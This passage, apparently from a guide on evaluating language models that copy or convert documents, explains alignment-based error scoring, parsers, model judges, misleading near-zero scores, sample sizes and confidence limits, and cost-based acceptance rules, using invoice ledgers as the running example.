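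Suppose another copy leaves out INV-4418, adds an invented INV-4440 after INV-4423, and has the wrong date for INV-4436. In the table below, the rows are the source and the columns are the copy. Each cell contains the best score for aligning the source up to that row with the copy up to that column.

| | Start | 4417 | 4423 | 4440 | 4431 | 4436 (wrong date) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | **0** | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
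| 4417 | −1 | **1** | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 4418 | −2 | **0** | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 4423 | −3 | −1 | **1** | **0** | −1 | −2 |
| 4431 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| 4436 | −5 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | **0** |

The program fills the table from the top left. It can reach a cell in three ways, and it keeps the one with the highest score:

- A diagonal step pairs the two lines. It adds 1 if they match and subtracts 1 if they differ, which is a substitution.
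- A step down subtracts 1 and leaves the source line without a partner, which is an omission.
- A step to the right subtracts 1 and leaves the copied line without a partner, which is an insertion.

Tracing these choices back from the bottom right gives the path in bold and this alignment:

| Source | Copy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4417 | 4417 | Match |
| 4418 | – | Omission |
| 4423 | 4423 | Match |
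| – | 4440 | Insertion |
| 4431 | 4431 | Match |
| 4436 | 4436 (wrong date) | Substitution |

A comparison by line number would also find three faulty lines, but it would class all three as substitutions. Alignment can produce the same error if the penalties are badly chosen. If the penalty for an unmatched line were 2 points, the best alignment would pair the texts line by line, because that would score −1 and the correct alignment would score −2.

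Pairing lines by invoice number is safer when every line has a unique one. Alignment is more useful for prose and for lists without identifiers. It treats a moved line as an omission and an insertion, so the tester still needs to check the order separately. Veitsman and colleagues also grouped neighbouring errors of the same type, so a long run of inserted words counts as one error.

### When a scorer needs a parser

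All these methods treat 1,250.00 and 1250.00 as different. If the company accepts either form, the scoring program needs a parser, which reads the output into fields and converts equivalent values to the same form. A parser is also necessary when the source and output have different formats, or when the order of some parts doesn't matter.

For the ledger, the parser would turn amounts into numbers and dates into a standard form, but it should keep invoice numbers as text to preserve leading zeros. Laban and colleagues warn that a scorer can't detect errors in anything its parser doesn't capture. They tested their own parsers by removing known parts of a document and checking that the score fell in proportion. If a tester deletes 40 of 400 correct records, recall should fall to exactly 90%.

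### Can a similarity score or a model judge replace it?

Writing a parser takes work, so a tester might prefer a general similarity measure or ask another model to judge the output. Laban and colleagues tested both options on 9,851 documents that had been through a round trip. They sampled across all 52 fields and all score levels so that badly damaged and nearly perfect documents were both well represented.

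They compared the parsed scores with character edit distance, word overlap, several measures that use a model to represent meaning as numbers, and scores from two model judges. The judges rated how equivalent the two documents were on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured agreement between methods by rank correlation, where 1 means that two methods put the documents in the same order.

GPT-5.4 was the best alternative, with a correlation of 0.634, but some documents were easy to score because much of their text was missing. Among the roughly 4,600 outputs whose length was within 20% of the original, its correlation fell to 0.474. Squaring this gives 22%, the basis for the researchers' statement that general measures capture at most 25% of the variance in the parsed scores. That statement holds only for outputs close in length to the original. For the full sample, the figure is 40%. Both percentages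 describe variation in rank, not in the scores themselves.

The methods also made different mistakes. Edit distance and word overlap penalised harmless changes in wording or layout, while the model judges gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The judges' mistake is worse when testing for silent errors.

This is good evidence against relying on an overall similarity rating, but it doesn't show how well a judge would do on one company's ledgers. The researchers compared the methods with their own parsed scores, not with human ratings, so some disagreements may come from parsing errors. They also combined all the fields, so a judge that ranked ledgers correctly and recipes correctly, but was stricter with recipes, would get a lower correlation. Cost is a weaker objection for a company than for the researchers, because scoring 300 ledgers at $4 to $5 per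 1,000 judgments would cost less than $2.

A company that wants to use a judge should first try it on the same damaged and correct records that it uses to test its other checks. Suppose the judge catches 60% of faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. If 5% of outputs are faulty, it will reject

0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 12.5%

If a better model halves the true failure rate to 2.5%, the judge will still reject 11.25% of outputs. Most of those rejections are false alarms, so its rejection rate hides nearly all of the improvement.

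### Scores near zero

Even an exact comparison can mislead if the model doesn't answer in the expected way. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company JetBrains used RULER to track its coding model's progress while extending the context window from about 8,000 tokens to 131,000. The model scored about zero on the question-answering parts but scored normally on retrieval and on combining information.

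The outputs showed that the model had continued the text with more questions in the same style instead of answering, and the scoring program had counted every such response as wrong. Kojic and colleagues blame the format of the prompt, not a lack of ability. Their explanation is plausible, especially since the model hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. But they give no corrected score, so we don't know how many questions the model could have answered.

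The format problem also lowered the total scores. At 64,000 tokens, the chosen training method scored 0.64 on RULER, and the two alternatives scored 0.52 and 0.33. The researchers therefore use these scores only to rank the three methods, not to measure the model's full ability. The ranking is reliable only if the format problem affected all three about equally.

The same report describes another cause of near-zero scores. Small thinking versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 sometimes reasoned without stopping, so they gave no answer. Kojic and colleagues limited the reasoning to 32,000 tokens. This failure would also affect real users unless their software had a similar limit.

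A tester should read some of the outputs behind any unusually low score before drawing conclusions about the model. Recording wrong answers, unreadable formats and missing answers separately also helps, because a company can fix a prompt or a parser much more easily than a model that misses invoices.

### How many documents to test

The editing experiments showed that errors cluster, so the company should count faulty documents rather than faulty lines. If one ledger has 60 wrong lines and the other 299 have none, that counts as one failure in 300 documents.

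A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent documents is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper limit is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no failures in *n* documents is 5%. At any higher rate, a result with no failures would be even less likely. The limit is roughly 3/*n*, so 300 documents without a failure give a limit of about 1%.

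A single failure raises the limit by more than half:

| Faulty documents | Upper limit with 300 documents | Documents needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.57% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.08% | 628 |

Before the test begins, the company has to choose the number of documents and the number of failures it will allow. If it starts with 299 documents and adds more whenever it finds a failure, it gives a bad system several chances to pass.

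A small test can also reject a good system. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance of passing a test that allows no failures in 300 documents, but a 97% chance of passing one that allows up to two failures in 628. Both tests have about a 5% chance of accepting a system that fails 1% of the time.

These limits apply only to documents like those in the test. If the company generated its test ledgers with a program, the limits don't cover handwritten corrections or a new supplier's layout.

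### Why repeated runs are not enough

Testing 300 different ledgers once each is more informative than testing one ledger 300 times. A model may give different answers to the same question, but every run of one ledger has the same layout, near-duplicates and difficult line. If that ledger happens to be easy, all 300 runs may succeed, even if the model would fail on harder ones.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 16 models and 99 programming problems. Each model tried every problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, 80% of the problems had either five passes or five failures, so the extra runs added little information.

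The design effect shows how much repetition inflates the apparent size of a sample:

design effect = 1 + (*R* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *R* is the number of runs per document, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same document. The median *ρ* in the study was 0.744, which gives a design effect of about 4 for five runs. If the same value held for ledgers, 300 runs spread evenly over 60 ledgers would give about as much information as testing 75 ledgers once each. Running one ledger 300 times would give about as much information as testing 1.3 ledgers once each.

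The correlation for a copying task could be quite different, because Zhou and colleagues used one programming benchmark and a setting that made the models' answers vary relatively little. They suggest measuring the correlation with two or three runs per problem. Repeated runs also show whether an error is intermittent, which helps in finding its cause.

Whether to repeat runs or add documents also depends on their costs. On this benchmark, repetition became worthwhile only when a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. A program can generate new ledgers almost for free, so one run per ledger is usually best. Repeating runs may be worthwhile for real documents that someone has to check by hand.

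Different ledgers may not be independent either, for example if many share a template. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated tests with 250 groups of related questions. The uncertainty was 1.4 to 2.1 times the estimate from a calculation that ignored the groups. Standard corrections exist, but *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for them to be reliable. A company with twelve templates and 25 ledgers from each therefore shouldn't treat them as 300 independent documents.

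### Reporting the worst cell

The full conversion test has 12 kinds of ledger, one for each combination of length and repetition. If the company divides 300 ledgers evenly among them, each kind gets only 25. A kind with no failures then has an upper limit of 11.3% on its failure rate, even if the limit for the whole test is 1%.

An overall rate can also hide a high failure rate in one cell. Three failures in 300 ledgers is 1%, but if all three are in the cell with 1,600 lines and many standing orders, that cell's failure rate is 12%, with an upper limit of 28%. The company should report the worst cell as "3 failures in 25, upper limit 28%, worst of 12 cells" alongside the overall result.

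The more cells there are, the more likely it is that one will look bad by chance. Even if every cell had a true failure rate of 1%, there would be a 27% chance that at least one had two or more failures. The company should therefore retest the worst cell with new ledgers and report that result separately.

To show with 95% confidence that one cell has a failure rate below 1%, the company needs 299 clean ledgers in that cell. To make the claim for all 12 cells together at the same confidence, it can divide the allowed 5% chance of error by 12, which raises the requirement to 546 clean ledgers per cell. If that is too many, the company can concentrate its testing on the kinds of ledger it receives and send the rest to a person.

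### Setting an acceptance rule

Laban and colleagues' cut-off of 98% after 20 edits doesn't account for how much harm an error does. An average score of 98% could mean that every ledger has lost 2% of its entries, or that one in 50 is ruined and the rest are perfect. A company needs a limit on the share of faulty documents, and the right limit depends on how much harm a faulty document would do.

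Failures that the company's checks stop have to be counted separately from silent ones. Suppose its test of 300 ledgers gives these results:

| Records | Released for payment | Stopped by the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 283 | 5 |
| Faulty | 0 | 12 |

The system saves $20 of clerical work per ledger. A stopped ledger costs $30, whether its records are faulty or the alarm is false, because someone has to examine it and may have to redo the work. A silent failure costs $1,500 on average, including wrong payments and the time spent recovering them.

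The 17 stopped ledgers cost $510, or $1.70 for each of the 300. The highest silent failure rate at which the system still saves money is therefore

(20 − 1.70) / 1,500 = 1.22%

With no silent failures in 300 ledgers, the upper limit on the silent failure rate is 0.99%, so the company can accept the system. A single silent failure would raise the limit to 1.57%, and the company should not then accept the system. The number of stopped ledgers matters much less, since doubling it would lower the acceptable silent failure rate only to 1.11%.

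If the 12 faulty ledgers had gone through unnoticed, the silent failure rate would have been 4% and the system would have lost money. A test that reported only "12 failures" would not show whether the faulty ledgers had been noticed.

An average cost may also be the wrong basis for the rule if a rare error, such as a very large payment to the wrong account, could do more damage than the company could withstand. The company should then set a stricter limit or require a person to approve very large payments.

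Strict limits take many ledgers to test. If a silent failure cost $15,000, the acceptable rate would be about 0.12%, and the company would need to test about 2,450 ledgers without a silent failure. The company would probably do better to add a program that compares every invoice number, amount and date with the original ledger. This would turn most silent failures into stopped ledgers, which cost $30 each.
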